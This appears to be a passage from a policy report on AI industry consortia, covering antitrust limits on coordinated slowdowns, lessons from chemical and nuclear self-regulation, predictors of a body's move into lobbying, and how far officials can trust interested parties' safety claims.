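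The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing competition with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would generally protect such requests.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may just share an opinion, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour is not enough by itself. The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. But the signatories asked for government support, so the statement also helps the defendants.

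If the court finds an agreement, a safety defence could fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies could argue that their case is different, since a delay to finish a safety test might improve the product. A general promise to advance more slowly would be much harder to defend that way.

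The plaintiffs are suing over the slowdown and have not challenged the planned authority. But Hassabis had listed coordinating a slowdown among the authority's possible functions, and doing that through a private body would be risky. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between laboratories or "at least" enabled them.

Ordinary technical standards carry some legal risk too. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. Because many states and cities routinely turned that code into law, the companies argued that they had been petitioning government. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1988 and left them liable for the harm the association's standard did in the market.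 An AI authority whose founders voted for a test that open models could not pass might face a similar claim.

In 2004 Congress gave standards organisations antitrust protection, but only if their procedures are open, balanced and based on consensus, with a right of appeal. The protection does not cover the companies taking part. So a broader membership would help the authority legally as well as politically, though it would also make strict tests harder to agree on.

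### Why one voluntary programme failed and another worked

Two older American programmes show how much the design of self-regulation matters. The first began after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, which required members to accept principles on safety and pollution and codes of management practice. The association did not require outside inspection in the early years and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

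Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in a 2000 article in the *Academy of Management Journal*, "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions". They followed about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory in which plants report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally produce. A plant that was expected to release 100 units but released 130 was dirtier than its peers, and one that moved from 130 to 110 was improving.

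The whole industry became cleaner over the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. Some of their estimates showed members improving more slowly than other firms. Members tended to be larger, better known and more polluting to begin with. These firms had the most to gain from a good reputation, and membership offered them one without any check on whether they had earned it.

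This design cannot fully separate the programme's effect from the characteristics of the firms that joined, because large, dirty plants might have improved slowly anyway. Non-members may also have copied good practices, which would hide a benefit. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address the first problem by comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%, so the disappointing result probably did not come from the choice of comparison group.

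American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Every company running a commercial reactor joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

INPO sent teams of engineers, many of them on loan from other operators, to inspect each plant for about two weeks. They watched people work, wrote a confidential report and graded the plant. Once a year, INPO's president revealed the grades at a meeting of all the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who thought he was endangering their business.

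Shame did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to close a plant, which INPO did not have.

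Emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the evidence for INPO is weaker in one way than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the regulator was also tightening its own rules. Rees relied mainly on interviews and internal documents. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

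| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Regular visits by engineers from outside the company | Accredited auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Consequence of failure | None set out | Bad grade before peers, higher insurance costs, possible action by the regulator | None set out |
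| Regulator behind it | Environmental agency, with no role in the programme | Nuclear regulator that could close plants | None with a formal role |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Hardly, since most sold power in separate areas | Intensely |

The difference in results is probably due mainly to inspection and the threat of a regulator. Responsible Care had neither in a form that could penalise members for neglecting the codes. Both industries feared a shared disaster, and the chemical companies had the example of Bhopal. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four industry programmes, and their findings support the point about penalties. The programme whose association was known to expel members attracted cleaner firms, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

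Competition may be just as important for AI. Most American nuclear operators were local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could show their mistakes to one another without losing customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same people. An inspector on loan from one laboratory would learn a rival's commercial secrets and might be tempted to fail its model just before release. The authority's plan to accredit outside auditors would reduce this problem if the companies did not choose and pay their own auditors.

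AI companies have something like the nuclear operators' fear of an accident at another firm. A reactor is difficult to build without the industry noticing, but a determined developer can release a powerful open model without joining any authority. If Meta and other open developers stay outside, members would have to run strict tests and could still be hurt by an outsider's accident. That gives them a reason to want compulsory membership, which only a government can impose.

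## Which features of a body predict a move into advocacy

Officials will have to judge the planned Standards Authority before it has a record, as they did with the AI Alliance in December 2023. They will be able to see only who funds it, who sits on its board, what its legal form allows, who controls its publications and what its members want from lawmakers. Any of these features might predict a move up the advocacy scale. Researchers have tested such features mainly on firms and trade associations, so applying the results to a research consortium takes some inference.

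### Large firms lobby, but often alone

Sean Lux, Russell Crook and David Woehr pooled the results of 78 earlier studies in their 2011 meta-analysis, "Mixing Business with Politics," published in the *Journal of Management*. They looked for causes of corporate political activity in political institutions, markets and firms themselves. Larger firms tended to be more politically active, and active firms tended to perform somewhat better.

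This result describes what firms do, so it doesn't imply that every well-known AI consortium will end up lobbying, even though they all include very large firms. A large firm can pursue its policy goals through the joint body, but unlike a small firm, it can also hire its own lobbyists and leave the joint body out of it.

Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) studied that choice in *Competition and Political Organization*, which the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2012. The article covers American lobbying on trade policy from 1999 to 2001. They matched 3,448 lobbying clients to industries by hand and calculated the split between individual firms and trade associations in each industry's trade lobbying. Most industries relied heavily on one or the other. Depending on the sample, individual firms did more than 90% of the lobbying in 40% to 55% of industries, and associations did more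 than 90% in 15% to 20%.

Firms were more likely to lobby alone in concentrated industries and in those whose products were hard to substitute for one another. Olson's theory would suggest the opposite for associations, since many small competitors should find it hardest to organise.

Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with a model of tariffs. Suppose two American firms, A and B, each compete with an import identical to their own product, which holds their prices down to cost. A can lobby for a tariff on its own product, or both can lobby for a tariff on the whole industry. The joint tariff will be lower, because each firm relies on the other to do some of the lobbying. For example, A could win a $2 tariff alone or a $1 tariff jointly.

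| | A lobbies alone for a $2 tariff | A and B lobby together for a $1 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Products differ a lot | A sells 90 units and earns $180 | A sells 95 units and earns $95 |
| Products are close substitutes | A's customers switch to B, so A sells 20 units and earns $40 | A sells 95 units and earns $95 |

These invented figures leave out the cost of lobbying. When customers can easily switch, A can't profit from a higher price unless B's price rises too, so the firms lobby together despite the free-riding.

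The measured effects are modest. Where the four largest firms' share of an industry's output was 10 percentage points higher, the share of lobbying done by individual firms was about 1.4 points higher, or about half that once Bombardini and Trebbi controlled for other measures of competition. Individual firms' share of lobbying was four to six points lower in industries with more substitutable products. It was lower in industries with moderately substitutable products than in those with the most substitutable products, which the model would not predict.

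Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, which points towards firms lobbying alone, but the leading chatbots are fairly close substitutes, which points towards lobbying together. The policy at issue also matters. An export-control order against one company's models gives that company its own reason to lobby, while a testing law covers every large developer, as an industry-wide tariff would. The model therefore yields no firm prediction for AI, but it suggests a possibility that most criticism of the Frontier Model Forum overlooks. A few large firms that already lobby alone may be content to leave their joint body to technical work.

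### What the Forum's members spend on their own

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives second-quarter 2026 federal lobbying figures for five of the Forum's six members. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but its figures come from the companies' own filings. Quartz (2026) gives the figure for Amazon.

| Forum member | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Share of the six |
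|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million | 27% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | 24% |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | 20% |
| Microsoft | $3.0 million | 14% |
| Anthropic | $2.0 million | 9% |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | 5% |

The total is about $21.8 million in three months. At that rate, the six companies spend the Forum's yearly revenue of $3 million in less than two weeks. Two technology trade associations in the same review, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent $500,000. By Bombardini and Trebbi's measure, the individual share would therefore be about 98%. That is too high because the review leaves out other associations that lobby on technology. If all the associations had spent a total of $5 million, the share would still be 81%.

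The lobbying filings cover every subject, including privacy, taxes and online safety, so they overstate what the companies spend on AI lobbying. Some of the lobbying overlaps with the Forum's work. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, the agency that received most of the Forum's filings.

The newer companies account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. Meta spent $5.8 million and Amazon $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), and both spent almost the same in the spring of 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta still spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The government watchdog group POGO found in *Boom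 in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

These companies can also coordinate outside the Forum. Fortune (2026) counted 324 lobbyists paid by six companies (Nvidia and all the Forum's members except Amazon) in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first. Of the 324, 31 worked for outside lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six. The AI industry had also committed at least $265 million to political action committees before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Quartz.

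All this fits the idea that the members don't need the Forum for politics, but the timing is weak evidence against it. Anthropic, one of the Forum's four founders, did not start lobbying until March 2024, eight months after the Forum's launch. If companies keep a joint body technical because they have their own lobbyists, the Forum should have been most political in its first year, when Anthropic had none. Instead, it filed its first public comment in September 2024 and did more policy work as its members' lobbying grew. This evidence is weak because the Forum hired its first employee below the executive director only in March 2024 and could hardly have run a campaign before then.

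The AI Alliance is a better counterexample. Meta spends more on lobbying than any other company in the table, yet it helped found an association that collects dues for advocacy. But the Alliance has more than 200 members, and many are start-ups without lobbyists. They all gain if the law does not restrict open models, whoever develops them. Bombardini and Trebbi would expect joint lobbying in that case. A founder's lobbying budget therefore seems to matter less than whether most members have one.

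### Who pays

A body with concentrated funding should follow its largest funders, because they can threaten to stop paying, and Barnett's study supports this. But following them leads to advocacy only when they want advocacy. The Forum gets all its fees from six companies and has stayed at level 1.

The Forum also appears to charge each member the same fee. Its first tax return, on Siviq, shows $2 million in membership dues, when it had four founding members, and $500,000 still owed to it. The next year it had six members and $3 million in revenue. Both totals would fit a fee of $500,000 per company. A body with equal fees is less likely to follow one dominant payer, although the Forum would still lose a sixth of its income if one of the six left.

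The AI Alliance's association gives its highest-paying members the most say, but the stated use of its dues predicts advocacy better than how concentrated they are among a few members. A body that collects dues for policy work will almost certainly spend them on it, and officials can read the stated use on a membership page long before any lobbying report appears.

### Who sits on the board

Two cases count against the idea that a board full of directors from policy departments might lead a body into advocacy. The Forum has many policy people on its board, and the AI Alliance's association has technologists on its board. The idea rests on the fact that directors from policy departments know legislators and may see the body as a tool for their own work.

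A director's department may show how a company sees the body. Google and OpenAI, two of the four companies with seats in the Frontier Model Forum's first year, had changed their directors by the time of its 2025 report. Both replacements worked in policy, so the companies evidently treat the seat as a policy job whoever holds it.

Outside directors do not always keep a body out of advocacy, though they should make it harder because they have no commercial reason to support it. ILSI's Mexican branch had them and still held a conference on soft drink taxes. Outsiders hold half the board seats at the AI Alliance's research charity, but the Alliance's companies put the advocacy in another organisation.

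### Who controls publication

Funders who can choose which findings are published can turn a research programme into campaign material. This control bears more on whether officials should believe a body than on whether it will lobby. For example, the tobacco companies' lawyers influenced some research projects, but the research council stayed out of legislative politics.

Safety research makes control over publication harder to interpret, because some secrecy is justified. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and kept private by companies. The proposal reflected its member companies' early thinking. The Forum's safety fund also supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the Forum described the set in its report, it was still awaiting a review of whether publication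 would help attackers. Few people would want those prompts online, but a company could use the same procedure to hold back an embarrassing result, and outsiders could not tell the difference unless someone independent made the decision.

### Legal form, sister lobbies and public money

A body's legal form predicts advocacy less well than a change in that form, such as the AI Alliance's split. Tax rules limit lobbying by charities but not by business leagues, yet the Forum and CHAI, both business leagues, have done no more advocacy than the Partnership on AI, a charity.

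A research body should have less reason to lobby if its founders use a second body, a sister lobby, for politics. But having a sister lobby also makes it almost certain that one of the two will lobby. The tobacco and semiconductor industries both used this arrangement, so the two bodies are best judged together.

Public money should discourage advocacy, because a government agency can stop funding a body that campaigns against its policies. US rules also forbid recipients to spend federal grants on lobbying. The Health Effects Institute, which gets half its budget from the EPA, has stayed out of arguments about what pollution limits should be. But public funding also gives a body something to lobby for. SEMATECH needed a new appropriation from Congress every year, and the farm bureaus that grew out of a government scheme became a powerful lobby. Steady money from an agency that also needs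 accurate answers seems less likely to lead to advocacy than money that depends on an annual vote.

### Whether members agree, object or leave

A body whose members want the same law can campaign for it without losing members. The AI Alliance's companies broadly agreed that governments should not restrict open models. The Partnership on AI's members disagreed about facial recognition, and the Partnership took no position on it.

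The Forum's members are divided too, since Meta's chief executive opposed the federal regulation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Stan reported that those three are planning a standards body separate from the Forum, where Meta has a seat. They may have other reasons for keeping it separate, such as the Forum's lack of enforcement powers.

Disagreement among the six member companies could explain the Forum's restraint as well as their own lobbying does. If the companies leave politics to their own lobbyists, the Forum should be equally quiet on subjects where they probably agree. But Meserole's testimony in June 2026 came closest to advocacy on antitrust protection for information sharing and on rivals who use a model's answers to copy it, and the companies have similar interests in both. That is only one hearing, but it favours disagreement as the explanation.

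Members who can object in public or leave easily should also restrain a body, because a divisive campaign would drive members away. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave have less reason to stay and argue, and that the most critical members are often the first to go. Access Now's departure from the Partnership removed a critic of the companies, and Mars's departure from ILSI removed a critic of ILSI's research. Both departures embarrassed the bodies, but they also left the remaining members more likely to agree with each other.

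It is sometimes easy to check whether a body's members are free to dissent. The AI Alliance allowed for dissent in its comment to NIST but not in its statement against SB 1047. A body that lets members attach their names, or a dissent, to each position gives officials much more information than one that speaks for all its members.

### Whether a law threatens the business

A research body is more likely to move into advocacy when a bill could restrict its members' main product. This fits the AI Alliance's campaign against SB 1047 and the growth in the companies' own lobbying. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, counted at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress and classed about half as attempts to reduce harm, according to POGO.

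However, SB 1047 would also have covered the Forum's members, and the Forum took no public position on it. Vehicle emission rules threatened the companies that funded the Health Effects Institute, which did not campaign either. A legal threat seems to predict that companies will respond, but not that they will respond through their research body. They also need to agree on what they want before they can use it that way.

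### Eight bodies coded by feature

The table below applies these features to the four AI bodies and four earlier ones, with SEMATECH standing for the chip makers' research bodies. The rules are simple enough for someone else to apply and dispute:

- **Companies pay most:** companies supply more than half of the income.
- **Outsiders on the board:** people from outside the industry hold at least half of the seats.
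- **Free to lobby:** the body's tax category sets no limit on lobbying.
- **Sister lobby:** the founders use a second, linked organisation for politics. Ordinary membership of a trade association does not count, because nearly every large firm has one.
- **Public money:** a government supplies a regular and substantial share of the budget.
- **Funders shape output:** funders, or staff who answer only to them, can influence what the body studies or releases.
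- **Member has quit:** a well-known member has left. This is a rough stand-in for freedom to leave, since a body with contented members would score "no" even if leaving were easy.
- **Shared position:** most funders want the same thing from lawmakers on the body's main subject.
- **Legal threat:** around the time of the founding, officials were already applying or considering limits on the members' main product.

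The columns run from the least to the most advocacy by the body itself. A range such as 1–2 means the record falls between two levels, for example because a body has urged a general policy but taken no side on a named bill. CHAI scores 1–2 because its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories without being officially asked. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Feature | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco research council | SEMATECH | Frontier Model Forum | CHAI | ILSI | Partnership on AI | AI Alliance |
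|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pay most | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders on the board | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Research arm only |
| Free to lobby | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Since 2025 |
| Sister lobby | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Since 2025 |
| Public money | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | ? | No | No |
| Funders shape output | No | In part | Yes | Yes | ? | In part | No | ? |
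| Member has quit | ? | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Shared position | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal threat | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Level, body alone** | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2 |
| **Level with sister lobby** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3, as planned |

Outside directors are not associated with less advocacy in this table, since ILSI and the Partnership both had them and both rank above the Forum in advocacy. Legal threats are no better as a predictor. Public money is a slightly better one, because neither of the two bodies that clearly had it went beyond level 1 on its own.

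Whether a body's funders shared a position matches the last row most closely. Four of the eight bodies had funders who wanted the same thing from lawmakers, and three of those four ended up with a lobbying organisation, either running or planned. The fourth, ILSI, had rules that forbade lobbying. None of the four bodies with divided funders ended up with a lobbying organisation.

The AI Alliance created its sister lobby about a year after it had reached level 2, so the lobby could not have been an early sign of that move. A table that recorded only the current position would make the lobby look like a cause of the move, when it was a consequence.

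### What eight hand-picked cases cannot show

The match between shared positions and lobbying could easily be luck. If three of eight bodies end up with a lobby and four of the eight share a position, all three would fall among those four about 7% of the time by chance (4 of the 56 possible combinations). But the table contains eight features apart from the sister lobby, so a reader looking for a pattern has eight chances to find one. If each feature had an independent 7% chance of matching this well, at least one would do so about 45% of the time.

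Hindsight can bias the coding. Anyone who already knows that the tobacco companies ran a lobby will easily decide that they shared a position, while a coder who knew only the 1954 membership list might have hesitated. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because American lobbying reports were much less complete before the 1995 Act, and the AI bodies have had between three and ten years to change, while ILSI has had almost fifty.

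The table's main limitation is that its eight bodies were chosen for their prominence, so it can't show what share of research consortia ever take up advocacy. It also can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. SEMATECH, for example, had public money, a sister lobby, and members in the same industry with the same foreign rivals, and comparing so few cases can't show which of these kept it to engineering work.

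### A study that could answer the question

A better study would start with a complete list of bodies, including obscure ones. Joint ventures that want the full protection of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act must notify the government, and the notices appear in the Federal Register. Researchers could take every research venture that gave notice between, for example, 2000 and 2015. They could then add research-minded business leagues and charities from the IRS's public list of tax-exempt organisations, since the notices alone would miss ventures that saw little antitrust risk.

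The researchers would then record each body's features at its founding, using bylaws, launch announcements, first tax returns and membership lists. The people recording these features should not know what the body did later. They would also record whether each founding member already had registered lobbyists, to test directly whether companies with their own lobbyists leave the joint body to technical work.

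A second team would score each body on the advocacy scale every year for ten years. Federal lobbying reports would show much of level 3, and agency dockets would show level 1. Level 2 would be harder to track, because public statements on bills are scattered across websites that change or vanish. The team would have to search state lobbying registers separately. If a body has a sister lobby, the team would score the body alone and the two together.

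Scoring bodies every year matters because some of them close. If a third of consortia shut within ten years, counting them as bodies that never lobbied would understate the group's tendency to lobby. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, avoids this by estimating the chance that a body moves up in a given year, among those that still exist and have not yet moved.

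The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of bodies with divided members reach level 2 within ten years, compared with 35% of bodies whose members share a position. Researchers would need about 140 bodies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more to detect smaller differences or to distinguish between features that usually occur together. Finding 280 bodies is realistic, given that Egerod and colleagues traced the lobbying of 733 business associations.

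Such a study could use bodies from earlier industries now, since those founded by 2015 have had ten years. The AI bodies would come later, because although the Partnership on AI reached its tenth year in 2026, the Forum and the AI Alliance will not until 2033. Researchers could still record the features of the Standards Authority on the day it launches, before anyone knows how it turns out.

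## How much an interested body's safety claim proves

Officials could predict perfectly whether a body will lobby and still not know whether to believe it. A research consortium that never contacts a legislator can still make safety claims, which are statements that a system, practice or threshold is safe enough, or that a risk is large or small. Its members often gain if officials accept those claims. Officials can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to work out how much that interest weakens a claim as evidence.

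### The same verdict from two bodies

Suppose an official thinks a practice is 50% likely to be safe, so that 100 of 200 such practices would be safe. If a neutral body calls 90% of safe practices safe and 20% of unsafe ones safe, it would call 110 of the 200 safe, and 90 of those (82%) would actually be safe. If an interested body calls 95% of safe practices safe and 70% of unsafe ones safe, it would call 165 safe, and only 95 of those (58%) would actually be safe.

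| | Neutral body | Interested body |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a safe practice safe | 90% | 95% |
| Calls an unsafe practice safe | 20% | 70% |
| Official's belief that the practice is safe after hearing "safe" | 82% | 58% |
| Official's belief that the practice is safe after hearing "unsafe" | 11% | 14% |

The interested body's reassurance is some evidence of safety, since it raises the probability from 50% to 58%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the first two rows. The neutral body is 4.5 times as likely to say "safe" when that is true as when it is false, while the interested body is only about 1.4 times as likely. A body that called everything safe would have a ratio of 1, and officials could ignore its safety claims.

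The bottom row shows that when the interested body calls a practice unsafe, the official should believe it almost as firmly as if the neutral body had said so, because the interested body rarely calls a safe practice unsafe.

If interested bodies made independent errors, it would take five of them saying "safe" to match one neutral body saying so. But AI industry bodies share members, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If three bodies rely on the same company's test results, their agreement gives the official no more evidence than one body's claim would.

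Officials also don't know the 70% figure. An official who thinks the body is equally likely to be neutral or interested should end up at about 67% after hearing "safe". A track record would normally show which it is, but an unsafe practice could look safe for years before causing a disaster.

### Claims that officials can check

Sometimes an official can demand proof. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) examines what happens when interested parties can withhold facts but cannot fake them. Milgrom and Roberts found that an official who reasons strategically and is well informed about the issue and the parties' interests may need only one interested source.

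An official who can verify any test score a developer shows will treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have each run the same danger test on a new model, with scores of 0 (harmless), 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the official will regulate each model according to its expected danger. If nobody shows a score, the official assumes the average, 50. The developers with 0 and 25 do better by showing theirs. The official then knows that the remaining models average 75, so the developer with 50 also shows its score. The last two average 87.5, so the developer with 75 does the same. Only the developer with 100 stays silent, and the official can infer its score.

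*Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in game theory, gives a shorter proof. The official assumes the worst that is consistent with the evidence the sender shows, so the sender proves the truth to avoid being judged more harshly than it deserves.

Several of the conditions fail for AI. The first is that officials must know what evidence exists. A developer might repeat a test, or try several versions of it, and show only the best result. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the developer runs one test and reports a pass, an official's belief in safety should rise from 50% to 82%, as before. But if the developer privately runs ten independent versions and reports a single pass, that belief should rise only to about 53%, because an unsafe model would pass at least one version 89% of the time and a safe one almost always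 would.

This uncertainty can hurt developers too. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) studied a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, can then run more in private, and chooses which of the extra results to reveal. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run, and the sender could gain from revealing results selectively, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the first experiment. An AI company with good results and no hidden failures would therefore have reason to want a way to prove that it ran no other tests.

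A developer may also have no bad result to hide because it never ran the test. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a review of this field of economics, Milgrom (2008) asks whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing is costly. An agency that reacts harshly to bad results but ignores missing ones gives developers a reason not to test.

The second condition is that developers have no good excuse for staying silent. In AI, they often do. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share general findings widely but keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, because full publication could help people misuse AI. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks, since without it companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. If 60% of developers with safe models keep quiet for such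 reasons, and 90% of those with unsafe models do, an official who thought a model was 50% likely to be safe should lower that estimate only to 40% when its developer keeps quiet.

An industry body's silence is even harder to interpret than a company's, because a consortium that works by consensus may say nothing if one member objects. If each of six members had an independent 20% chance of blocking a warning that the staff wanted to issue, the warning would appear only about a quarter of the time, even when the danger was real.

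Milgrom and Roberts also considered officials who know less. Competition between interested parties does not generally make up for what these officials don't know, but it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because each side then reveals what the other would rather hide. This partly describes the dispute over open models. Companies that sell access to closed models have a reason to publicise the dangers of open ones, and the AI Alliance has a reason to publicise the benefits. On other subjects the companies' interests align. Few of them would volunteer evidence that developers should pay more when their models cause harm, and the groups that want such evidence usually lack access to the models.

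### Claims that officials cannot check

Many safety claims are judgements that outsiders cannot verify at the time, such as a statement that a danger threshold leaves enough margin. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies statements that require no sacrifice to make and that the listener cannot check. It finds that a biased expert can still convey some information, but only in broad categories, and can convey more when the expert's and listener's preferences are closer.

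Let the state of the world be how permissive a rule can safely be, on a scale from 0 (only the strictest rule is safe) to 1 (a very loose rule is safe). The company knows the true value and the official does not, and every value is equally likely. The official wants a rule that matches the true value, while the company wants one that is looser by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Each side's dislike of a rule grows with the square of its distance from the rule that side wants.

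If *b* = 0.1, the company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the official believed its reports, a company that knew the true value was 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the rule it wanted. If the official learned to subtract 0.1, the company would report 0.7.

The official can trust the company if it chooses between two vague messages. The company says "the rule must be strict" when the true value is below 0.3 and "the rule can be loose" when it is above. The official can only guess the middle of each range, and so sets the rule at 0.15 or 0.65. The company wants a rule 0.1 looser than the true value. If the true value is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is equally far from both rules, so it has no preference. If the true value is 0.2, it wants 0.3, so it prefers 0.15 to 0.65. It admits the danger because exaggerating safety would lead to a much looser rule than it wants.

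The same reasoning limits the number of possible messages. For the company to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *N* messages, this extra width adds up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1, the length of the scale. With *b* = 0.1, the sum is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two are possible. With *b* = 0.01, up to seven are possible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, so the company's statements convey no information.

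The official therefore learns more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance. After "strict", the true value lies within a range of 0.3, so the official's rule is wrong by at most 0.15. After "loose", the range is 0.7 and the rule can be wrong by as much as 0.35.

This result depends on which way the company leans. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, works through the algebra for a sender with the opposite bias, who wants a lower value than the listener does. With a bias of the same size, the boundary moves to 0.7. In the example, the sender would be a company that wants stricter rules than safety requires, perhaps because they would burden a rival. Its reassurance would then be more precise than its call for strict rules. An official who does not know which way a company leans cannot tell which of its statements to trust more.

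Dean also notes that the model always allows an outcome in which the listener ignores everything and the sender talks at random. An agency that dismissed every industry statement might produce this outcome, since companies would have no reason to choose their words carefully.

The example assumes that the company knows the true value, while AI developers are often unsure how dangerous their own models are. It also assumes that lying has no consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most theories of direct communication in two groups, those in which senders can withhold information but not lie and those in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, in which senders can lie without penalty. Real safety claims mostly fall between the two, because officials cannot fully check them but a company that makes a false one may later lose customers or face a lawsuit.

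### What studies of sponsored research found

The 70% in the opening example is invented, but researchers have measured how often sponsored work favours the sponsor. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry links (29 of 31) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others (10 of 75). When Barnes and Bero controlled for other factors, only an author's link to the industry predicted this conclusion. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded the research.

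The BMJ reported that authors with industry links were "88 times" more likely to find no harm. That figure makes sense as an odds ratio, but the ratio of percentages is about seven, which is still very large.

Passive smoking does cause disease, so these percentages show how often each group gave a false reassurance. Suppose both groups would always have said "not harmful" if that had been true. An official who saw a 50% chance that passive smoking was harmless, and then read one review saying so, should have raised that estimate to about 52% if the author had industry links and to 88% if not.

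Medical trials show a smaller effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by drug and medical device manufacturers with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table's risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

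| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other trials | 95% confidence interval | Cochrane's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not given |

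The third row is based on four papers, so it is too uncertain to show anything. The last row suggests that sponsored researchers were more likely to write conclusions that their own results didn't support. An official who reads only the summary of an industry report is exposed to that extra bias.

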